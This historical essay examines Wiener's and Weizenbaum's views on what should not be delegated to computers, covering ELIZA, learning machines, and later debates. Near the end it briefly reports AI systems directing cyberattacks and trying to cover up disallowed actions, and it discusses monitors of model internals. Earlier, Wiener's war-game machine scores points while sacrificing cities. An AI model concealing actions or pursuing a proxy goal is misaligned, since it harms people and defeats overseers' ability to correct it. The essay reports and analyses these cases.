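# Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum on what should not be delegated to computers

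## Who Wiener and Weizenbaum were and what they had built

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) and Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) were professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped build the computing technology of the twentieth century and later warned the public about its use. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Weizenbaum, a programmer, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program that many people regard as the first chatbot. Both men wrote about delegation, meaning handing a task or decision to a machine and acting on its output without working it out again. Examples include a bank letting a computer sort its checks and an army letting a computer choose its targets. Wiener held that people who delegate must keep control of the purpose and the power to intervene. Weizenbaum held that some tasks should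 not go to computers at all, however well computers perform them.

### Norbert Wiener

Wiener, whose father taught Slavic languages at Harvard, took his doctorate there and did further work in England and Göttingen. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gun has to aim at where the bomber will be. Wiener looked for a way to calculate that position from the bomber's path so far. According to Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, this work led to cybernetics, a science of systems that use information to steer themselves.

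The central idea is feedback, which means correcting an action by comparing its results so far with the goal. For example, if someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the thermostat switches the heating on. It switches the heating off when the room reaches 20, and the cycle starts again when the room cools. Nobody has to calculate in advance how much fuel a cold night will take, because each new measurement corrects the last action. But nothing in the loop tests whether 20 degrees is a sensible setting, so the thermostat will keep an empty house at 20 degrees all winter.

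In *Cybernetics* (1948) Wiener argued that the fast electronic computer could be the central part of such a loop. Thermometers or photoelectric cells would supply it with readings, and it would drive motors in response. As Bynum recounts, Wiener expected this to produce automatic factories, and he feared that they would devalue the human brain as the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. He met union leaders, managers and policy makers to discuss what to do about it. He did not oppose the machines themselves, and he also worked on medical devices, including a "hearing glove" that turned speech into touch for deaf people.

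Wiener's best-known act of protest came in 1947, when the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter refusing a research scientist's request for a copy of a paper. The scientist was working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company, and Wiener had written the paper for the National Defense Research Committee, a wartime government body. In the letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

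Wiener acknowledged that his refusal had little practical force. The government owned the paper and could supply it, so he was protesting only *pro forma*. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, praised the refusal as honorable but judged it to be of limited utility. The letter is about giving knowledge to people rather than delegation, but it shows a conviction that Wiener later applied to machines, that whoever hands over a power remains answerable for what happens next and should think about that beforehand.

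Wiener wrote most fully about machines and responsibility in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers published in 1950 and heavily revised in 1954. He returned to the subject in a 1960 *Science* article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", and in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book published in 1964, the year he died.

### Joseph Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin, where his father was a furrier. According to his obituary in The Independent, the family left Nazi Germany in 1936, when he was thirteen, and settled in Detroit. He studied mathematics at Wayne University, with a break for wartime service as an Air Force meteorologist, and stayed on to help build a computer there. In the mid-1950s he joined General Electric, which was building ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting), a computer system for the Bank of America.

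The bank was struggling with the volume of checks. Berry quotes figures in *The Limits of Computation* showing that Americans wrote about four billion checks in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and that the number was still climbing. ERMA read characters printed in magnetic ink along the bottom of each check, so that a machine could do the sorting and bookkeeping that clerks had done by hand. Weizenbaum designed the computer's instruction set, the basic operations its hardware could carry out.

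Asked years later whether he had thought about the social effects of the job, Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron, in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), "Not in the slightest", and explained that it had been too much fun. By then he viewed the job more harshly. Without the computer, he said, the banks might have had to decentralize or reorganize in some other way. This is speculation, and he offered no evidence that the banks had been close to any such reform. But it shows he had come to believe that handing a task to a computer can also keep people from asking whether the task should exist in that form.

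After ERMA, Weizenbaum wrote SLIP, a set of routines for list processing. This technique handled chains of symbols, such as words, when most programs handled numbers. Existing list-processing languages were awkward to run at a shared computer center because the operators had to remove the tapes for Fortran, the usual language, and load another system. SLIP worked inside Fortran, and Weizenbaum said in a 1994 interview, *GE Computer Department Reunion*, that he believed this was what first caught MIT's attention.

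At MIT, Weizenbaum worked within Project MAC, a large program on time-sharing, which lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. Each user typed a line and got a line back, and seemed to have the machine to himself. To Weizenbaum, the obvious next step was to have these exchanges in English. He built ELIZA there and published a paper on it in January 1966. The Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the work, according to the paper's first page.

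### How ELIZA turns a sentence into a reply

The user typed a statement on an electric typewriter connected to the computer and pressed the carriage return twice. The program then went through the following steps, which Weizenbaum (1966) describes in detail in *ELIZA*.

1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Keywords can carry a rank, and a keyword of higher rank displaces a lower one that came earlier in the sentence.
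2. At a comma or period it discards text. If it has already found a keyword, everything after the mark goes; if it has not, everything before the mark goes. The program therefore only ever works on a single phrase or sentence.
3. It tries out templates that belong to the keyword until one fits. The template (0 YOU 0 ME) fits any phrase that contains "you" and ends in "me", with each 0 standing for any number of words. It cuts "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
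4. It builds a reply from stock words and pieces of the user's own sentence. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) calls for the third part, "hate", and yields "What makes you think I hate you".
5. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content, or in some cases a reply that it had prepared from something the user typed earlier.

Suppose a student types "I am worried about the exam, and nobody will help me." The program finds the keyword "I", then drops everything after the comma. What remains fits a template for "I am" followed by anything, and the program replies "How long have you been worried about the exam". The student then types "I think everybody else is ready." "I" comes first, but Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. The program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of".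 When the student types "The library closed early", the program finds no keyword and prints "Please go on".

The program discarded the most serious thing the student wrote, that nobody would help, because it came after a comma. Its replies still sound attentive. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear but little English, who catches only the words "I am" and, wanting to seem interested, asks how long the speaker has been whatever came next.

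The keywords and rules were not part of the program itself. They sat in a separate file, a script, which anyone could replace, and by 1966 there were scripts in German and Welsh. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, in which the client does most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose. The understanding in the conversation comes from the speaker, who credits the other party with knowledge and insight. (His first idea, he recalled in 1994, had been a bartender.)

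ELIZA's original code was missing for decades, and most of the versions people later tried were other programmers' imitations. Researchers have since recovered the code from the MIT archives, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes getting it running again on a restored copy of the time-sharing system on which Weizenbaum wrote it.

### What disturbed Weizenbaum

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the DOCTOR script. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

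The anecdote does not quite support a word as strong as "delusional." The secretary may not have believed that anyone was listening; people also write things in diaries that they would not want a colleague to read. The story does show that people confided in ELIZA even when they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum had written the 1966 paper partly in the hope that explaining how the program worked would end people's fascination with it, but an explanation would not necessarily have done so.

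Some psychiatrists troubled him in a different way, because they wanted to use the program on patients. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised him on SLIP, saw ELIZA as the beginning of automated therapy. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer terminals, like rows of telephone booths, where people could talk to a therapist program for a few dollars a session, as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. Weizenbaum said in 1984 that he detested the notion of computerized psychiatry. A clinic built on such a program would be fully delegating the care of patients, whereas a secretary who typed her troubles into DOCTOR was using a curiosity in her own office.

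Weizenbaum was writing about how programs fool people before he built ELIZA, although he encouraged the story that he had cheerfully built a toy, seen what people did with it and turned against his field. In 1962, while still at General Electric, he published "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", a two-page article about a program that played five-in-a-row. He wrote that anyone who creates an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time, and he proposed to measure success by multiplying the share of observers fooled by how long they stayed fooled. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, builds on this article to argue that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA as a chatbot, but as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a computer's output. The 1966 paper sketches experiments of that kind, and an unpublished outline in the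 MIT archives goes further, but Weizenbaum never carried the experiments out.

Shrager's argument about what the program was for is persuasive, and it is consistent with Weizenbaum's later account of his surprise. Weizenbaum had expected a clever program to fool people for a while, but he seems not to have expected them to grow attached to it, or professionals to propose treating patients with it.

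Weizenbaum had also voiced his worries about computers in society before ELIZA became public, though ELIZA later gave him his best example and an audience. At a 1965 symposium of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, he called computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and complained that few of his colleagues would admit it. He predicted that computer people would one day publish their own version of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with its clock showing how close the world is to catastrophe, and that the hands would be at five minutes to twelve. The historian Zachary Loeb argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a community of critics that included the writer Lewis Mumford, and was not a lone prophet.

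### Whether the two men met

Weizenbaum arrived at MIT in 1963 as a visiting associate professor, according to MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*. The biography in IEEE's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (1995) dates the visiting post to 1964, and a footnote by Shrager implies the same year. The earlier date is better supported, because it comes from the university that employed him and Weizenbaum gave it himself in the 1985 interview. In the same interview, he remembered arriving shortly before President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963.

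Wiener died in March 1964, so he and Weizenbaum overlapped at MIT for at most fifteen months, and probably much less if Weizenbaum's memory of the assassination is right. In February 1964 a news magazine printed an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, next to a report on Project MAC, in which the engineer Robert Fano compared stopping such technology to stopping a river on its way to the sea. But there is no known record of a meeting or a letter between Wiener and Weizenbaum, and Weizenbaum did not mention Wiener when he talked about his career in 1985 and 1994. The known link between them is Weizenbaum's (1972) *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, which quoted Wiener eight years after his death. It appeared in *Science*, which had published Wiener's own warning in 1960.

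## Wiener: people must keep the purpose and the power to intervene

Wiener first gave the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Many people believed that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. They usually drew the comforting conclusion that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it is doing. Wiener rejected both the belief and the conclusion. He argued that machines could go beyond some of their designers' limits, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

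### The program that beat its programmer

Wiener's main example was checkers, for which Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a program that improved with practice. The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move by multiplying a few quantities, such as control of squares (command), freedom to move (mobility) and number of pieces, by fixed weights and adding the results. It then plays the move with the highest score. Because the weights never change, a trick that works against the machine once will keep working. Samuel's program was what Wiener called a learning machine, which goes back over its past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won.

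In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener mentions 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose one move scores 2 for command, 2 for mobility and 3 for pieces, and another scores 3, 1 and 1. With the weights 9:4:4, the first move wins by 38 to 35. If the machine changes the weights to 10:3:2 based on its record, the second move wins by 35 to 32. Without anyone instructing it to, the machine now puts controlling the board ahead of taking pieces.

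Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He concluded that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control. This is a large conclusion to draw from a win over Samuel, who was no checkers expert. Wiener admitted in the 1964 book that Samuel learned to beat the program again with a little instruction and practice. The program also won once in a publicized 1962 match against Robert Nealey, but according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people exaggerated the achievement over time.

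Still, a programmer who loses to his own program has not foreseen its moves, and one such case was enough for Wiener's argument. But the example doesn't show any danger. Samuel knew that his program would play legal checkers and try to win. Only its methods could surprise him, and they affected nothing outside the game. Wiener worried about people using the same technique where a surprising method would have wider effects.

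### Why an off switch is not enough

Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But a machine no cleverer than its operators can still work much faster than they do, and it may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. People can then criticize what it did, but too late to change anything. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he has time to react.

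A reliable off switch helps only if the operator knows when to press it. Wiener explained this with an example from neurology. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he falls over because he cannot feel what position his body is in. Human control is a feedback loop like a thermostat's, and a thermostat with a broken thermometer will not keep a room at 20 degrees, however good the furnace is.

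Wiener describes an automatic bottle factory that works as programmed and still harms its owner. The owner programs it for maximum productivity and finds out too late that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. After six months the owner has about 7 million unsold bottles and is bankrupt. He could have avoided this by setting a different goal, such as making only as many bottles as he could sell. He could also have kept the bad goal and counted his stock every Friday. The first count would have shown 280,000 surplus bottles, which he could have survived.

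Either remedy would have saved him, and Wiener's best-known sentence depends on this. In it, he warns that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere effectively once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Writers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, still quote this sentence. The warning is conditional because people can tolerate a badly chosen goal in a machine that they can watch and stop. The harder it is to watch and stop, the more exactly they have to get the goal right.

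Wiener's other example was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game in which somebody has defined what counts as winning. Suppose the game gives one point for each enemy base destroyed and takes nothing off for cities lost at home. A strategy that destroys 90 bases and loses every city scores 90, while avoiding the war scores zero, so the machine picks the first. Wiener called this "a nominal victory on points" that sacrifices everything the country's people care about, including national survival.

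### Wishes and failsafe devices

Wiener had been making this point for years. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted that machines would do what people asked for, even when people should have asked for something else.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener made the point with "The Monkey's Paw," a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. An English couple with a talisman that grants three wishes asks for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that their son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish their son back, and when his ghost knocks at the door, they use the last wish to send it away. It had never occurred to them to say that they did not want the money if it meant their son's death. Wiener wrote that magic is "singularly literal-minded", and he expected the same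 of automation, particularly of machines that learn.

People often ask for things carelessly and usually come to no harm. Wiener thought this was because they normally get what they want in stages and can turn back if they don't like how things are going. For example, someone who asks a builder for a bigger kitchen can still object when the builder marks the wrong wall for demolition. People lose this protection if the whole process runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

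Wiener concluded that automation would demand more thought from people, though many had hoped it would demand less. A person doing a job can look a little way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they come up, but the designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee every step. He added that people had survived their poorly thought-out goals partly because they lacked the power to carry them out.

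Many people at the time hoped to limit the danger with failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. For instance, a pump that empties itself when it fails is better than one that explodes. Wiener approved of such devices for dangers that engineers already understood. But an engineer has to think of a failure before he can make it harmless, and the bottle factory bankrupts its owner while all its equipment works properly.

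Wiener advised designers to be sure of the machine's purpose, but he did not resolve a difficulty with this advice. Designers who cannot recognize a danger in advance cannot account for it when they specify the purpose, so following the advice takes the same foresight as building failsafe devices. The power to intervene is therefore the more dependable safeguard, provided that somebody knows when to use it and is willing to.

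### The gadget worshiper

Wiener thought that some people would rather not have the power to intervene. He used the term "gadget worshiper" for a kind of engineer or manager who admires machines because they are free of human limits, and who is especially impatient with people's unreliability. Such a man picks meek subordinates, and he is delighted to find that he can control a machine even more completely, without any objections. Wiener said that such people existed under both capitalism and communism.

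He also suspected a second motive, which he admitted was harder to prove. The gadget worshiper may want to escape responsibility for a terrible decision by handing it to a device he does not fully understand but which has "a presumed objectivity". Wiener saw the same wish in shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and in the practice of giving a firing squad some blank cartridges, which lets each man hope he did not fire a fatal shot. He predicted that the official who starts an atomic war will soothe his conscience this way.

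Suppose a hospital manager closes a ward because a program recommended it. The manager chose the program, set its goal and decided to act on its answer. But he can tell the staff that he had no choice given the numbers, and they will find it hard to dispute a calculation they cannot follow. This gives him a motive not to use his power to intervene, which is a worse problem for Wiener's scheme than a missing off switch. Wiener gave no evidence of how common this motive is, and a manager might also follow a program because its record is better than his own.

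### What Wiener would give to machines

Wiener adapted a biblical saying to advise people to render "unto the computer the things which are the computer's" and to keep for people what belongs to people. He considered this advice equally far from gadget worship and from the view that any mechanical aid to thinking is blasphemy.

Wiener divided tasks by whether anyone can say exactly what counts as success. The rules of checkers determine who has won, so a machine can play the game and learn it without help. Many human activities have no such test. Wiener compared them to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. He wanted a person involved in such work because the brain can handle vague ideas that a computer of his day would have had to reject as formless.

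Wiener worked this out most fully for translation. A good translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gave its own readers, and Wiener did not believe that linguists could turn this into formal rules. Even if one machine translated an English text into Danish and a second translated it back, a person who knows English would still have to judge whether the result meant the same thing. He therefore proposed that the machine offer several versions of a sentence and that an expert translator, acting as critic, choose the best. The machine would learn from the expert's corrections. Wiener thought that the expert could handle considerably more text this way, and that the machine might eventually need the critic only for an occasional refresher course.

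Wiener held that all this applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine could help pick out the facts a doctor would use, but he saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He expected that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths. He objected partly to the permanence. Medicine changes, and Wiener wanted people to keep reconsidering how they divided the work with machines.

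These limits are mostly conditions on how machines are used, and Wiener did not argue that translation or diagnosis belongs to people by nature. Wiener's reason for keeping the human critic would no longer apply if someone found an adequate formal test of a good translation. He did say, without conditions, that any sensible person would put human purposes first in dealings with machines.

Atomic war was the hardest case for Wiener's rule, because no one had the experience to serve as the critic. He considered people experts on war only if they had fought under conditions much like the present ones, and no one had lived through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The damage to cities, health and morale could only be guessed. He suspected that the most hopeful guesses would prevail, since admirals, generals and missile companies all needed to believe that a country could survive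 such a war. A programmer could add points for surviving cities to the war game, but he would have to guess how many cities a strike would destroy.

Wiener's rule comes close to implying an outright ban, though he did not go that far. If a task needs an expert critic and no such expert exists, people cannot safely delegate it. A general deciding alone would also be guessing but, unlike a machine playing for points, can hold back for a reason that nobody listed in advance.

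### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, arguing that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that it does not work by magic, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. According to Samuel, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

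Wiener's main argument doesn't need a machine with a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out his instruction, whether or not it wants anything. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener denied that the danger lay in an independent will and located it in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this paper level-headed and called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid", but Wiener's earlier phrase also describes the bottle factory of 1960 very well.

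Samuel's other claim, that nothing comes out which has not been put in, is true in the sense that the programmer's rules and the games played determine everything the program does. That does not mean the programmer can foresee what it will do. The rules of arithmetic determine the product of two twenty-digit numbers, but people still have to work it out. Wiener drew this distinction in 1964, when he remarked that a programmer who had foreseen all the program's habits should have beaten it easily. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) also rejects the idea that programmers can accurately predict what their programs will do. Samuel concedes much of this when he refers to "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer need not have thought of everything that follows from his rules.

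Samuel's criticism is stronger against another part of the 1960 article, where Wiener compared machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman owner. He argued that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and warned that the dominance of machines was coming nearer. But a slave has purposes of his own, and Wiener never explained where a machine would get them. His fables add to the confusion. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him, so he is acting on his own purpose, not taking an order literally.

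### Two of Wiener's claims against evidence from 2026

By 1981 Samuel believed that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. Recent evidence on diagnosis challenges Wiener's rule. In October 2026 Microsoft announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). According to a Korean news report (박, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. For emergency cases, the report gives scores of 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

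Simulated cases can show that a system selects useful tests and reaches the right diagnosis from the results, but not whether patients would do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. A study with real patients is planned at a Boston hospital. The comparison also left out the specialists and teams who normally handle such difficult cases. Unlike a new patient's case, a published case has a known answer, which provides the kind of clear test that, in Wiener's scheme, makes a task suitable for a machine.

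The comparison was between a machine and doctors, whereas Wiener had recommended a doctor using a machine. The results still raise a problem for him. The system got about 50 of the 304 cases wrong, which is a good reason to want a human check. But a doctor who would have been right in only 36% of the cases might overrule more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Wiener's critic was an expert whose judgment people could trust. His rule gives much less protection when the critic knows less than the machine.

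Wiener's claim that understanding comes late has held up better. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the learning machines behind current AI. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding these networks, toward research likely to help with safety within 18 months. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

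One reason Lindsey gave was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another was a growing need for forensic investigation, after AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Through such investigations, people understand what a system did only after the fact, as Wiener described, although the post does not measure the delay. Anthropic's researchers are also developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These could give operators some of the information Wiener said they would lack, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

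## Weizenbaum: some tasks should not be given to computers at all

In a 1972 article, Weizenbaum called Wiener's 1960 article "remarkably prescient" and quoted its claim that people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. Wiener had expected understanding to lag because machines work fast and learn. Weizenbaum thought the claim had come true for a different reason, because some programs had grown too large for anyone to understand and their authors had left.

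Weizenbaum had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years, adding one technique to another until they worked. By the time people relied on a system, most of its original programmers had moved on to other work, and no small group could explain it any longer.

### Programs that nobody can explain or change

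According to Weizenbaum, decisions then follow rules that nobody knows explicitly. Nobody can change those rules either, because a substantial change to a program that people do not understand will probably break it.

Suppose a programmer finds that the maps in a targeting system misplace the bridges in one province, and he adds a line that lowers the priority of every bridge there. Two years later he leaves. Someone corrects the maps, but the line stays in. Other parts of the program now depend on the lower priorities, so a new programmer who finds the line doesn't dare delete it. The officers who use the system get target lists that are biased against those bridges, though nobody intended this.

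Wiener thought operators would eventually understand their machine, but too late, while Weizenbaum thought they might never understand it. They would also find it hard to intervene, even with an off switch, because they could no longer do without the system. His example was the operating systems on some large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could get rid of. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted on the website Edge, he extends the point to any structure, saying that a computer becomes indispensable once people have integrated it thoroughly enough.

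Weizenbaum concluded that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says". His father used to settle arguments with the words "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author, work out what that author valued and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense, so nobody could dispute their output in the same way.

Taken literally, this goes too far. A general who bombs a village because a program listed it has still decided to bomb it, and Weizenbaum himself accused policy makers of abdicating their responsibility, which they could only do if they had it. But he was right that there may be nobody who can give the reasons for the decision. Wiener's gadget worshiper hides behind a machine to escape blame. In Weizenbaum's account, the reasons can be unavailable even when nobody is trying to escape blame, because an honest official who asks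 why the village was on the list will not get an answer.

Weizenbaum exempted two programs from this criticism. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and MATHLAB did applied mathematics. Both rested on explicit theories, so unless MATHLAB contained an error, a user who rejected one of its results was disagreeing with a mathematical theory. For instance, if a program gives x² as the integral of 2x, anyone who knows calculus can check the result by differentiating x² to get 2x.

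This exemption depends on how a program works, not on what people use it for, so a targeting program based on an explicit theory would also qualify. In the 1972 article, Weizenbaum hints at a further objection when he complains that people ask how to make data banks safe and no longer ask whether they need them. But he did not yet have an argument for withholding a task from a computer that people fully understand and that performs the task well.

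### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

In 1976, Weizenbaum wrote that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes the passage.

Weizenbaum was not predicting that computers would fail. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that his book sets no limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain (page 210). In the book, he also warns against declaring something impossible for computers merely because people do not yet know how to do it (page 198).

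Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs (page 213). People learn about the world by growing up in it as human beings, while a computer has to acquire its knowledge through a different kind of experience. For example, a program that had studied every published custody ruling would still have no experience of being a child whose parents were separating.

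Weizenbaum distinguished judgment from calculation. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his remark that a decision reached by logic alone is "nothing more than a determined calculation", with only one possible outcome. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), describes a related contrast between deciding, which people can eventually program, and choosing, which requires judgment and involves emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

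Suppose a sentencing table gives fourteen months for a particular theft by someone with a particular record. Anyone who can read the table will get fourteen. Then the judge hears that the defendant stole food for his sister's children, and has to decide how much that should matter. A programmer could add a row for thefts committed to feed relatives, but somebody would first have to judge how many months that motive should change the sentence by.

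Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and added that they can also flip coins. He wrote that they might even get some cases right, but "always and necessarily" on bases that people ought to reject. The coin shows why accuracy alone would not have satisfied him. A court that acquits an innocent man by tossing a coin reaches the correct verdict but still wrongs him, because nobody considered his case. The comparison does not fit a program that takes the evidence into account, so Weizenbaum needed a separate reason for rejecting that kind of program.

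In the same passage, Weizenbaum makes a milder argument that because people do not now know how to make computers wise, they "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (page 227). This argument would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer, but the "always and necessarily" claim still would. The two are consistent only if wisdom about human affairs requires having lived a human life. In that case the "now" makes little difference, because better programming could not give a computer that life.

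The philosopher James Moor criticized this step in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), where he argued that Weizenbaum confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat the members of a tribe better than any of them could, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing drugs for one. Moor held that people can find out how well a computer makes decisions only by investigating it. In principle, he would have barred computers only from setting people's basic goals and values.

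Moor's examples favor his case because bacteria respond to a drug in much the same way whatever the patient's customs, so an outsider can learn what matters. It is less clear that an outsider can learn how much a mother's remorse should count. Joshua Lederberg (1976), a Stanford geneticist, disliked much of Weizenbaum's book but agreed that compassion and judgment rest on the lifelong experience of having been human. He added that people should choose their human moral leaders on the same grounds.

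### The applications he wanted people to avoid

In his last chapter, Weizenbaum described the kinds of application he would avoid. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) quotes his descriptions. The first kind represents "an attack on life itself", and Weizenbaum grouped with it any system that would substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The second has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects".

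Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that the rule about side effects would stop almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century. Speech recognition illustrates the difficulty. Weizenbaum expected governments to use it for eavesdropping, and wrote that its chief sponsor, the Department of Defense, saw it as a long step toward a fully automated battlefield. Lederberg agreed that it might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but pointed out that it could also spare millions of office workers the mindless job of typing up other people's words. Weizenbaum's rule gives a reason for caution but no way to weigh that reason against the benefits.

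Weizenbaum did not offer these criteria as a law for everyone. He wanted each scientist to have the courage to refuse work that an inner voice condemned, and in 1972 he had already called it "thoroughly immoral" to build something on the grounds that somebody else would build it anyway. Buchanan replied that nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, so hearing that he has consulted it is little reassurance. Buchanan also thought scientists owed the public reasons for stopping a line of research as well as for continuing it.

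John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a similar worry about the book's statement that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy found this menacing because it would take a priesthood to apply it to any particular case. Weizenbaum answered that he had meant the opposite, that people do not need experts to tell them what is right. This answers the charge that he wanted a priesthood, but it does not give two conscientious programmers a way to settle a disagreement about whether to build a speech recognizer.

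### Programs that people can test or question

Lederberg and Buchanan had worked on DENDRAL, one of the two programs Weizenbaum had exempted in 1972. They agreed with him that large programs are hard to understand, but they thought there were ways to cope with this.

Lederberg expected that some problems could be solved only by programs that had grown beyond what any author could write out in detail. His answer was to test such a program, treating it as an experiment "to be validated only by experience", rather than trust it just because people think they designed it cleverly. He was less sympathetic to the book's claims about the mind. He read Weizenbaum as prophesying that no machine would ever emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree, and he called the arguments for this "mainly repetitious assertions of his personal faith".

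Testing works well when results come in often and people can survive the failures. A hospital can compare a program's advice with what happened to several hundred patients. Nobody can do that with a program that advises on nuclear war, as Wiener had pointed out. Weizenbaum mentioned a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971. The engineers could correct that program and carry on, but he warned that a similar error in a military system could launch missiles.

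Buchanan answered that programs should be able to explain themselves. A program becomes less dangerous if it can show how it got from the problem to the solution and if people can question its assumptions. He also wanted managers to understand the basis of a program's decisions and to be able and willing to override them. He thought this approach was close to Wiener's view that people should give computers the computer's part of a common task, and much more constructive than refusing to do the research.

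Buchanan had already helped to build one such program, MYCIN, which advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". A doctor could ask why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. Moor reports that in an early evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

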